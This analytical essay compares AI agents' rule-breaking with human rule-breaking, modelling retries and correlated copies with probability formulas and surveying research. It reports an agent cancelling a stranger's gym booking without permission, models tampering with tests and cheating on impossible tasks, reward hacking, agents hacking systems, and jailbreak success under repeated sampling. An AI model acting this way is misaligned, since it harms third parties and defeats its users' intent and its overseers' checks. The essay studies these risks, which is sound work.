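# How tireless persistence and mass replication make AI norm violations unlike human ones

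## The comparison between human and AI rule-breaking

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It plans a step, takes it, reads the result and repeats this until it finishes the task or stops. People now give agents errands and office work that other people used to do, and the agents sometimes break rules. Researchers trying to predict how often this will happen have a long record of human conduct and a much shorter record of agents. It is unclear how far the human record applies to systems that can keep trying for days and run as thousands of copies.

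A case reported in the Australian press in August 2026 shows that an AI agent can break norms in an ordinary setting. Andrew Bird, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, wanted an agent to book his gym classes because they filled up fast. He used OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant, with Anthropic's model Claude. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, which draws on reporting by the broadcaster ABC, the agent found it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird, who was fourth on the waitlist for a class, then asked whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had cancelled the first person's reservation as a test, and that Bird was now third. He told it to undo the change, but it could not, so the stranger would have to rejoin at the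 back. The booking software checked whether users had permission to make reservations or join waitlists for other people, but not whether they had permission to cancel for them.

The Next Web puts the cancellation before Bird's request, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* and Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, put it after. The order affects how much Bird is to blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had asked for something no legitimate feature of the software could provide, but that argument is much weaker if the agent acted before he asked. In an earlier post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird wrote only that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, not that it had done so. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* is dated 30 April 2026, more than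 three months before the press coverage. The whole case relies on one user's account, and Information Age reported considerable public scepticism about it because of his job. The case is still enough to show what kind of rule is at stake, but it is not evidence of how often agents break such rules.

### What a human assistant would probably have done

Nobody gave a human assistant the same errand, so this comparison is a judgement. A person with that request would probably look for an option on the website, perhaps ring the front desk, and then report that they couldn't change the list. Few would test whether they could cancel a stranger's place, and fewer still would test it on a live booking.

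Human assistants have a clean record on gym bookings partly because some would not cancel a stranger's reservation and partly because others never learned that they could. Most do not know how to send commands straight to a booking system. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI had simply found the flaw "faster than a human ever would". An agent with the technical skill does not share the second group's limitation, so mainly the first group's conduct helps predict what it will do.

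Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Bird told his agent to leave other members' bookings alone, and he would not have told a human either. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) points out that ordinary requests depend on shared context and on constraints that speakers expect listeners to work out. Otherwise, users would need an endless list of prohibitions, such as not cancelling strangers' reservations, not posing as gym staff, and not offering the person in first place money to leave. Graham Barlow, a journalist at TechRadar, now tells the agent in each prompt to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to do nothing irreversible without asking. This broad rule would have covered the gym case, but the agent still has to judge what an ordinary user may do.

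The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, classed the incident as "specification gaming", in which an agent technically achieves an objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. That diagnosis rests on the assumption that the agent either lacked the relevant rule or failed to apply it, and tests of unstated rules suggest that failure to apply them is common. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter built 205 scenarios in which the request looks simple but the right response depends on a constraint that the agent can discover by exploring its surroundings. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of them. Earlier tests had examined whether models can represent social norms or reason about them explicitly, while *NormAct* (2026) tests whether they act on unstated norms during ordinary tasks. Three AI planners for embodied agents, such as robots, did not reliably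 do so without prompting.

These failure rates do not describe everyday work, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to contain a hidden constraint and most errands have none. The rates also date from the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better. They are still evidence that a model can know a norm and break it, which matters for any argument that starts from what a model has read.

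### Terms

A *norm* is a rule, written or unwritten, that people expect one another to keep. An *unspoken requirement* is a norm that nobody put into the instructions because any competent person would know it. A *violation* is a single act that breaks a norm, whether intentionally or not. According to the fullest account, Bird's agent committed at least two violations, by booking outside the permitted window and by cancelling the stranger's reservation.

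A *lapse* is a violation that is out of character for whoever commits it, as when a careful bookkeeper fudges one receipt at the end of a bad week. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, such as fudging receipts whenever the totals fail to match. A single violation is not enough to tell which of the two is behind it. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories will usually refuse to behave as Bird's agent did. If he is right, those models have a disposition to refuse, but that does not establish whether the gym cancellation was typical of the model Bird used.

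A *base rate* is how often a kind of violation occurs in a stated population, and it means little unless we know what the count is divided by. Suppose twenty human assistants make 1,000 gym bookings in a year. Fifty of those are for full classes with a waitlist, and in two of the fifty, the same assistant cancels a stranger's place. The base rate is then 5% per person, 0.2% per task and 4% per opportunity. All three figures are correct, but comparing the human rate per task with the AI rate per opportunity would make the AI look twenty times worse even if the two behaved identically.

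The count per person has no obvious equivalent for AI systems. A *model* is one trained AI system with a particular set of numerical weights. A *copy* is one running instance of a model, with the same weights as every other copy. A *run* is one copy working on one task from start to finish, often over many attempts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that each running instance has its own context and behaves as a distinct entity, even where many come from a single specification. Bird said his model was Claude Opus 4.6, so his assistant was one copy of a model that many other people were using at the same time. The argument about copying depends on whether those copies count as many workers or as one worker in many places.

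### The inference from human rates

People mostly follow unspoken requirements, and observation can show how often they break them. AI models learn from human-written text, which is full of those requirements, and they now do jobs that people used to do. So a model in such a job should break unspoken requirements at roughly the rate a person would.

This inference is attractive because a company about to deploy a new model has years of experience with staff and none with the model. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, already recommend borrowing controls from the management of people where the analogy holds: giving each role only the permissions it needs, making sure that no single actor can both start and approve an important action, and keeping an audit trail. The inference goes further than this because it also applies numbers drawn from human staff to the model.

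Even among people, though, the rate of rule-breaking varies greatly with the situation. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 participants to report ten die rolls for a payment that rose with each number reported. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Other participants handed the reporting to a simple machine. When they had to specify which number the machine should report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% did. The norm and the payment were the same throughout, but participants differed in how openly they had to ask for the lie. An inference from a human base rate to an AI therefore needs a rate from a human situation that matches the AI's.

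The same researchers also gave one group of participants' written instructions to both human agents and language models. People and models overwhelmingly followed the instructions that asked for honesty. People carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions that asked for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60% of these in an income tax declaration task and about 95% in the die-roll task.

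This is the closest thing to a direct test of the inference, but it isn't very close, because people explicitly asked these models to cheat, whereas nobody asked Bird's agent to cancel a stranger's booking. The models were also old by late 2026: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, the result shows that a model's disposition can differ from people's on a single short task, so the inference can fail for reasons unrelated to persistence or replication. Stating the norm also helped. The most effective warning that Köbis and colleagues tried was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's own instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective.

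The inference that a model trained on human text will behave like a human is also weak, because reading is only part of how a model learns. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in agents to further training that rewards a model for results a program can check, such as working code. Such a reward covers only what the program checks, and it is easier to check that a booking exists than that nobody lost a place to make room for it. In *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026), Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that developers train models to follow users' instructions, and that those instructions can clash with other things people expect of an agent, such as not hacking into systems.

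### Two objections: persistence and copying

Even if none of this mattered, and a model on a single attempt were exactly as scrupulous as a competent person, two objections to the inference would remain.

The objection from persistence is that an agent may commit more violations per task because it keeps trying after failures that would make most people give up. A human assistant trying to book a class that turns out to be full tries one or two things and reports back, and after that has no further opportunity to break a rule. An agent that responds to each failure by trying something else creates a new opportunity with every attempt. Its violations per task can therefore rise even if the chance of a violation on any given attempt is the same as a human's. That chance may rise too, since an agent that tries the permitted routes first will eventually have only forbidden ones left.

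Axios described the agents in the incidents of summer 2026 in similar terms, reporting that they kept looking for another way through when they met a barrier. Tuquero reported that some agents are trained to be highly persistent and are sometimes given impossible tasks, and that some of them then looked for ways to cheat, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. But persistence is not itself a violation. Axios also reported that Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas, which a mathematician would regard as stamina. The gym case is a poor example of persistence because the agent found the flaw within an evening, without a long series of failures. According to its own message, it cancelled the stranger's reservation to see whether it could.

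The objection from copying is that AI violations may cluster even if their average rate matches the human one. Suppose a hundred human assistants each look after one gym member, and one in a hundred would cancel a stranger's reservation if the software allowed it. The gym loses one booking, finds out and fixes the software. If the assistants are instead a hundred copies of one model, most may cancel strangers' reservations in the same week, or perhaps none will, depending on whether the model is disposed to do so in that situation. Across many models and kinds of software, the average could still be one in a hundred, but the violations would arrive together, and an organisation that had planned for occasional violations spread over time would be unprepared. Reid and colleagues argue that one flaw, repeated identically across a population of agents, produces failures at a scale with "no analogue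 in a workforce of independently minded employees". They add that the threat of dismissal, which restrains human staff, does not apply to agents. They assume that employees act independently of one another, which evidence could confirm or refute.

The persistence objection and the copying objection can each hold without the other. A single agent left alone for a week with a task it cannot finish could commit far more violations than a person would, without any two happening at once. A thousand copies that each try only once would show no unusual persistence, yet they could all make the same wrong move on the same morning. If only the persistence objection is right, the human violation rate per task is too low for an agent, though the human rate per attempt might still apply. If only the copying objection is right, the human rate may give the correct long-run average but a badly misleading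 picture of the worst week.

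## How retries and copies change the arithmetic of rare violations

The persistence and copying objections can both start from a violation that is rare on any one attempt. For example, a worker, whether a person or a copy of a model, might have a 1% chance of breaking a rule each time it tries a task. A few short formulas can separate the effect of many attempts from the effect of many copies.

### Many attempts by one worker

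Let p be the chance of a violation on a single attempt, so that the chance of getting through the attempt without one is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the next, the chance of getting through k attempts without a violation is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one violation is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, a person who gives up after 3 attempts has about a 3% chance of breaking it at least once. An agent that makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance, even though it is just as scrupulous on each attempt.

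The 95% figure, however, assumes that every worker has a 1% chance of breaking the rule on each attempt. An employer who watches a thousand people make one attempt each and sees ten violations cannot tell whether that is true or whether ten people would always break the rule and the other 990 never would. In the second case, the share of workers who ever commit a violation stays at 1% even after 300 attempts each, because the ten violators all break the rule on their first attempt.

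More realistically, workers differ by degrees. Statisticians often use a Beta distribution to describe how a probability varies across a population. With parameters 0.1 and 9.9, the average chance of a violation per attempt is 0.1/(0.1 + 9.9), which is again 1%, but half of the workers have a chance below about 1 in 16,000, and fewer than one in five are above the average. The share who get through k attempts without a violation is the product of (9.9 + j)/(10 + j) for every j from 0 to k − 1. After 300 attempts that product is about 71%, so about 29% of workers have broken the rule. The workers most inclined to break it do so early, and further attempts add few new violators because the remaining workers have very small chances.

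Share of workers who break the rule at least once:

| Attempts | Every worker has a 1% chance | Chances vary as Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% of workers always do it, 99% never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 29% | 1% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 44% | 1% |

This is a serious problem for extrapolating from human records. If people stop after three attempts, their records would show at least one violation in 3.0% of cases under a uniform chance and 2.7% under the Beta distribution, a difference that only a very large sample could detect. For an agent that makes 300 attempts, the same two assumptions give 95% and 29%.

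The table also leaves out repeat violations. If workers keep working after a violation, they average three violations each over 300 attempts under all three assumptions, but in the last column one worker in a hundred commits all the violations.

### What repeated sampling has found in real models

Among copies of one model, the chance varies mainly with the task. Researchers have measured this variation by running a model on the same task many times, although the early work counted correct answers rather than violations. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000.

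Both gains are large, but they fall well short of what the formula would give if all the problems were equally hard. If every problem had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, the first figure would have reached practically 100%. With a 0.02% chance, the second would have reached about 86%. Retrying doesn't help when the chance of success is zero. The Pythia family of models solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

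Retries matter more for violations than for correct answers, because a violation can do harm without anyone picking it out from the other attempts. A correct answer among thousands of wrong ones is useful only if someone can identify it, and Brown and colleagues found that common methods of doing so stopped improving at around 100 samples.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why the averages rise so slowly. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Averaged over many problems, the failure rate often shrinks only as a power law, in proportion to k raised to a fixed negative power. The researchers showed that this happens when enough problems have a chance of success very close to zero and, under mild conditions, only then.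 *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already used a Beta distribution to describe how the chance of success varies across problems. For Beta(0.1, 9.9) the power is −0.1, so each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the share of workers who have never broken the rule by only about a fifth.

Schaeffer and colleagues found similar behaviour in data on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safety training. The data covered 159 harmful requests to several models. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers' average success against it rose faster than any power law because they eventually succeeded on every request, leaving no very hard cases to slow the average.

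The closest of these experiments to ordinary rule-breaking used no jailbreaks. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When they took one response per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random responses per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer reached 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. Phi-4 went from 1.0% to 27.1%. Larger and newer models may refuse more consistently, but the Llama and Qwen results show that two models can look equally safe on one response per request and differ by about ten percentage points after 10,000.

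### When each failure raises the chance

Every attempt in these experiments started afresh, but a persistent agent usually remembers its failures, so its hundredth attempt may be quite unlike its first. If p_j is the chance of a violation on attempt j, given that none has happened yet, the chance of at least one violation is 1 minus the product of (1 − p_j) over all attempts.

Suppose the chance of a violation is 1% on the first attempt, rises by one percentage point with each failure, and stays at 10% from the tenth attempt onwards. The chance of a violation is then about 6% over three attempts, 43% over ten and 93% over thirty. At a constant 1% per attempt, it would be 10% over ten attempts and 26% over thirty. People who always stop after three attempts never reach the riskiest ones, so an employer could not discover the higher risk from their records, however many people it observed.

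Such a rise could come from running out of permitted routes, but there is also some evidence of a change inside the model. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. They compared the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, for the two kinds of story and used the difference to measure how badly a task seemed to be going. They used no examples of cheating to build this measure. When they told the models that a fix had failed for the Nth time, the measure rose with N and flattened out after about ten failures. Changing the number of seconds the test had taken produced no comparable rise.

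The researchers then tracked the measure through coding tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. In Qwen3.6-27B, it rose over the ten turns before the model tampered with a test and barely changed over the same stretch in runs without cheating. Subtracting the "going badly" pattern from the activations cut cheating on one task from 97% to 39%, and adding it on another task raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

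These results make a rising chance plausible, but they do not give the values of p_j. In 73% of the runs without cheating, the measure at some point reached the level at which cheating began in other runs. The artificial changes were also about ten times larger than the natural rise, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues think the natural rise probably accounts for only part of the cheating. The pattern also differed between models, and in GPT-OSS-20B the measure was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated.

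A first violation may also make later ones more likely. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a series of games that they could win by cheating. Three of the five models tested cheated, often only after several games, and once a model had cheated, it was almost certain to cheat again. The formula for at least one violation gives the chance that a run includes any cheating, but a run that continues after the first violation may contain many more.

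### Many copies making one attempt each

If 1,000 workers each attempt a new kind of task once, independently and with the same 1% chance of a violation, the expected number of violations is 10. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is about 3, so the count will nearly always fall between 4 and 16.

Suppose instead that the workers are copies of one model and so share the same disposition. There is a 1% chance that every copy will break the rule and a 99% chance that none will. The expected number of violations is still 10 (1% of 1,000), but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

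Most real groups of workers will fall between independence and this extreme. Let ρ be the correlation between any two workers' outcomes. If one worker breaks the rule, the chance that another does so on the same kind of task is p + ρ(1 − p). With ρ at 0.1, learning of one violation raises each other worker's chance from 1% to about 11%.

The same quantity determines the variance of the total, which is the square of the standard deviation. Each of N workers contributes p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of workers contributes ρp(1 − p). Adding these gives:

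Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Correlation multiplies the variance by the factor in square brackets. Dividing the number of workers by that factor gives the effective number, N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], which is how many independent workers would leave the same uncertainty about the average rate.

For 1,000 workers with a 1% chance each:

| Correlation ρ | Expected violations | Standard deviation | Effective number of workers |
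|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any pair of workers, more than triples the standard deviation of the number of violations. At 0.1, the 1,000 workers provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones, and anyone using their results to update an estimate based on people should give them only that much weight. If the workers' shared chance of a violation follows a Beta distribution at that correlation, there is about a 65% probability of no violations and roughly a 6% probability of 50 or more. Both outcomes would be extremely unlikely if the workers were independent.

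Adding copies does not solve the problem. With independent workers, the share who break the rule settles closer to 1% as the group grows. With ρ at 0.1, the standard deviation of that share never falls below about 3 percentage points, and the effective number of workers never exceeds 10, even with a million copies. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate mathematical model. It shows that when a fleet of agents shares one underlying AI model, the average loss in the worst cases stays above a floor however large the fleet becomes. Because its numbers are illustrative, the paper shows how such a floor would arise but not how high it is, which in practice depends partly on how similar real models' errors are.

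For a fixed number of workers, copying changes how much the number of violations varies, but not the expected number. Persistence does change the expected number. If each of the 1,000 workers made 300 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of breaking the rule, about 950 workers would break it at least once, compared with 10 if each made one attempt. But if every worker either always or never breaks the rule, the number who ever break it stays at 10.

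### When the spread matters

A company that pays a small, fixed sum for each violation, and can afford an occasional large bill, might reasonably care only about the average rate of violations. In the long run, it pays for 10 violations per 1,000 tasks whether they happen one at a time or all together.

That changes if harm grows faster than the number of violations. One cancelled gym booking is a nuisance, but a thousand cancellations on one morning might close the gym for the day. Suppose, for illustration, that harm in units equals the square of the number of violations. Independent workers then produce an average harm of about 110 units. If the workers instead share a disposition, so that either all of them violate the norm or none do, a 1% chance of 1,000 violations produces an average harm of 10,000 units, although the expected number of violations is the same.

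Correlated failures also make checks less effective. A company might have a second worker check the first, so that a violation gets through only if both fail. If each fails 1% of the time and they are independent, both fail once in 10,000 cases. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, both fail about 11 times in 10,000, and if they are copies that always fail together, the check catches nothing. A copy of the same model is therefore a poor checker unless a different role or different instructions make it behave differently.

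The harm also depends on how many violations a team can undo before the damage becomes permanent. If the limit is 20 and the workers are independent, more than 20 violations would occur less than 0.2% of the time, so the team could undo nearly all violations. With an all-or-none disposition, the team would usually have nothing to undo, but when violations did occur, it would face 1,000 at once and fail to undo 980. Over the long run, it would fail to undo 98% of all violations, even though its capacity is twice the average number of violations.

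Insurers face a version of this problem. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports a warning from an executive at the insurance broker Aon that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price correlated losses from a failure at an AI provider. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) divides the possible sources of such losses into single points of failure, outside events that affect many otherwise independent deployments, and interactions between agents. The variance formula is the same for all three, since ρ measures how much violations cluster, whatever the cause. The remedies differ, because isolating agents from one another can stop a fault from spreading between them but doesn't change a disposition they already share.

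### Forecasting violations too rare to appear in tests

The 1% rate used so far is an assumption. Many violations that matter are much rarer, and a developer may not see one before release. As Angell and colleagues point out, a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, will produce one a day on average. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find none.

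*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from small tests to larger numbers of queries. The researchers estimated the probability that the model would respond to each test query with the unwanted behaviour. If p_i is that probability for query i, the chance of at least one such response across n queries is 1 minus the product of (1 − p_i). Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers used the ten highest in the test set to fit a curve for how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

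Researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. For misuse, such as requests for dangerous chemical instructions, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the behaviour.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and measured how each affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. But a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent with real tools. The test queries also came from the same source as the "deployment"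 queries, whereas real users may bring situations that no test included.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI addressed that last difficulty by starting from users' past ChatGPT conversations. They had a new model write the next response in each conversation and counted the misbehaviour to predict how often it would occur after release. They then compared the predictions with what happened, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments in all. Among types of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the types that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests.

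This is a much more direct source for an AI base rate than the conduct of human staff, but it covers one response at a time rather than a run of hundreds of attempts, and its predictions can be far off. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking, a kind of reward hacking, per 100,000 responses, and the actual figure was 35.2. For a persistent agent making 300 independent attempts, the predicted rate would give about a 0.5% chance of at least one violation, and the actual rate about 10%. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which may be fixable.

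## What people do: tiring, giving up, and sometimes failing together

Anyone forecasting from human conduct needs to know how many times people try before they stop, and how much one person's violation makes another's more likely. Psychologists have measured persistence with unsolvable puzzles. Evidence on how one person's violation affects the likelihood of another's comes from software engineering, obedience experiments and dice games.

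### How long people keep trying

Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998), in *Ego Depletion*, asked 67 psychology students to skip a meal before coming to a laboratory that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. They told some students to eat only radishes while sweets lay in front of them, let others eat the sweets, and gave a third group no food. Every student then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or retracing a line, which was impossible. Students could ring a bell to quit, and the experimenter stopped anyone still working after 30 minutes.

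The radish group gave up after about 8 minutes and 19 attempts on average. The group that ate sweets lasted about 19 minutes and the group with no food lasted about 21, and both groups averaged more than 30 attempts. In a second experiment, 39 students tried the same kind of puzzle, most of them after agreeing to make a speech about tuition fees. Those who had freely chosen to speak, on either side of the issue, quit after about 14 minutes. Those who had no choice lasted about 23 minutes, and those with no speech to make lasted about 25.

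Baumeister and colleagues concluded that self-control and deliberate choice draw on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this "ego depletion". If they were right, people would give up because they had run out of this resource, and an employer could predict when that would happen.

The ego-depletion effect did poorly in large replications. A 2010 analysis of published studies had put its size at *d* = 0.62, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Hagger and colleagues (2016), in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, ran one procedure in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people and found a *d* of 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero. Supporters of the theory objected that the procedure was unlike those most depletion studies had used.

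Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) answered that objection in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* by having experts on depletion propose the tasks. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people, and 20 of the laboratories used tracing puzzles. Participants there first crossed out every letter "e" on a page. On a second page, half continued as before and half followed a harder rule that depended on the neighbouring letters. Everyone then tried to trace three figures, two of them impossible, for up to 20 minutes.

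Across all the laboratories, the effect was 0.06, not statistically significant, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of the expected size. In the tracing task, though, people who had followed the harder rule quit about 27 seconds sooner, after 16.4 minutes rather than 16.9. The planned exclusions removed 30% of participants, far more than the researchers had expected, but including everyone raised the overall effect only to 0.08.

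The measurement of persistence still holds. People who were given a mostly impossible task and were free to leave at any time kept going for about 17 minutes and used about 20 sheets. The average time would have been higher without the 20-minute limit, which many of them probably reached.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of a violation, twenty attempts carry about an 18% chance of at least one, compared with 3% for the three attempts assumed earlier for a person who gives up quickly. People therefore have more opportunities to violate a norm than the simplest comparison with a tireless agent suggests, though still far fewer than the agent.

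These figures come mostly from students with little at stake. An employee with a deadline may keep trying for days, while one with other work waiting may stop after a minute. The experiments measured how long people persisted, not whether they cheated, so they help estimate the number of attempts but not the chance of a violation in each attempt.

### Why people stop

If hard thinking doesn't use up a resource, something else must explain why people find it unpleasant and want to stop. *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (Kurzban et al., 2013) proposes that the feeling of effort signals what else people could be doing. The mental processes needed for demanding tasks can handle only a few at a time, so using them for one task means giving up their next-best use. On this account, people feel that loss as effort, which pushes them to switch to something more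 worthwhile.

*Feeling the force*, a study of brain activity during simulated workdays, explains that even daydreaming can compete with a task, because it is always available and immediately rewarding. A hard task leaves less room for daydreaming than an easy one, so people give up more by continuing it. If the reward for finishing is fixed, the task becomes less worthwhile as the hours pass, and the paper's model predicts that people will put in less effort.

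This would explain why people give up on an unsolvable puzzle even if willpower is not a resource that runs out. Each failed attempt makes success look less likely while the alternatives stay as attractive as before. The explanation also fits the common experience of being too tired to continue a tax return but not too tired to start a film.

The evidence does not settle the matter. In the experiment by Vohs and colleagues, people who had done the harder first task reported more fatigue but no less motivation for the second. This is hard to explain if performance declines because people lose motivation. *When do we experience effort?*, published in January 2026, rejects the idea that effort signals cost. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* treats the question as open and tries to combine several explanations: the energy a task uses, the appeal of other activities, limits on how much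 the brain can process at once, and a gradual weakening of the brain's control systems as they work.

These theories mostly agree that people stop without anyone else having to make them, whether because their control weakens or because something else looks better. An AI agent assigned to one task has no body to rest and usually no other task competing for its attention, and whoever pays for the computing bears the cost of another attempt. Unless training has taught the model to recognise a hopeless task, a developer has to make it stop, for example by limiting time, money or attempts.

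### What tiredness does to rule-following

Fatigue also causes violations. Hospitals require staff to clean their hands at set points, such as on entering or leaving a patient's room, and everyone who works there knows the rule and the reason for it. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) studied how often 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals, 65% of them nurses, followed this rule, using records of 13.7 million opportunities to clean their hands. According to Newswise's *Hospital workers wash hands less frequently toward end of shift*, units on the soap and sanitiser dispensers read the staff's electronic badges.

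Compliance fell from about 43% in the first hour of a 12-hour shift to 35% in the last, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet (2015), a US government patient safety site. Dai and colleagues estimated the fall at 8.7 percentage points in their statistical model. The fall was steeper when the work was more intense and when people had worked longer hours in the preceding week. Longer breaks between shifts raised compliance again, especially among people whose compliance was low at the end of the previous shift.

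The recovery after rest suggests that many of these extra violations were lapses. The same nurse, with the same training and view of the rule, cleaned her hands more often after a longer break. Dai and colleagues did not assign people to long or short shifts, so other changes during the day, such as in the mix of patients, may explain part of the pattern.

But tiredness accounts for only a small share of the violations. Staff missed 57% of opportunities in their first hour, when they were freshest. If compliance fell steadily from 43% to 35% over the shift, staff would miss 61% of opportunities on average. Keeping everyone as fresh as in the first hour would then prevent about one violation in fifteen. The rest must have other causes, such as haste, habit, a badly placed dispenser or doubt that compliance matters this time.

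The hospital figures are also a reason not to assume that people nearly always keep important rules, because staff broke a written rule that protects patients' lives at more than half of their opportunities to follow it. The rate also depends on when it is measured. UCLA Anderson Review describes related research by the same team in which hospitals began monitoring individual workers electronically. Hand-washing increased until about the twentieth month, then declined, and by the third year it was back to the level of the first month.

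A worker that never tires therefore lacks one cause of lapses, but also lacks a reason to stop. Which difference matters more depends on what determines the number of opportunities to lapse. In a job like hand-washing, the work sets that number, because a nurse enters as many rooms as there are patients to see. A tireless worker would have the same opportunities and slightly fewer lapses. When a task cannot be finished, the worker sets the number by deciding when to stop, so lacking a reason to stop is likely to matter far more.

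Suppose a person has a 1% chance of a violation on each attempt and stops after 20 attempts, while a tireless worker has a 0.5% chance but continues for 300. If attempts are independent, the person has an 18% chance of at least one violation and the tireless worker has a 78% chance. Halving the rate is a generous allowance for the absence of fatigue, given how little difference fatigue made in the hospitals. It may also be too generous because repeated failure may itself make a model more likely to cheat, as the experiments by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggested.

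### How people differ

An average rate hides large differences between situations and between people. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 565 experiments, covering about 44,000 choices, to find out who lies and when. The experiments used four kinds of task. In one, a participant could send another a false message about which option paid more. In the others, participants privately flipped a coin, rolled a die or searched for pairs of numbers adding up to ten, then reported a result that determined their payment.

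Researchers cannot see who lied about a private die roll, so they estimate the share of liars from the totals. If one in six people should have rolled the lowest-paying number but only one in twelve reports it, about half of those who rolled it must have lied. Gerlach and colleagues used this method to put the share of liars at 52% in the average die-roll experiment and 30% in the average coin-flip experiment. They also found that laboratory studies produced more dishonesty than field studies, that dishonesty varied with age and gender, and that journals had probably published an unrepresentative selection of results.

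These averages may be a poor guide to a human base rate. *Meaningless Means #3* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2023), a post on the blog Data Colada, argued that they depend on which studies researchers happened to run. One die-roll study that found no lying had tested 12 Franciscan nuns. Another study, coded as showing that everyone lied, had included only people who chose a less generous game because it let them cheat. The coin-flip average included a single paper 48 times, because it covered 16 countries with three conditions in each, all with a chocolate as the prize. Counting that paper once would have raised the average from 30% to 35%.

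Gerlach and colleagues accepted two of the corrections and recalculated the shares as 50% and 30%. The gap between the two tasks remained, but they agreed that it reflects the incentives and participants in the studies available at the time. Hertwig said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying* that estimating how likely people are to behave dishonestly requires considering the situations and temptations they face.

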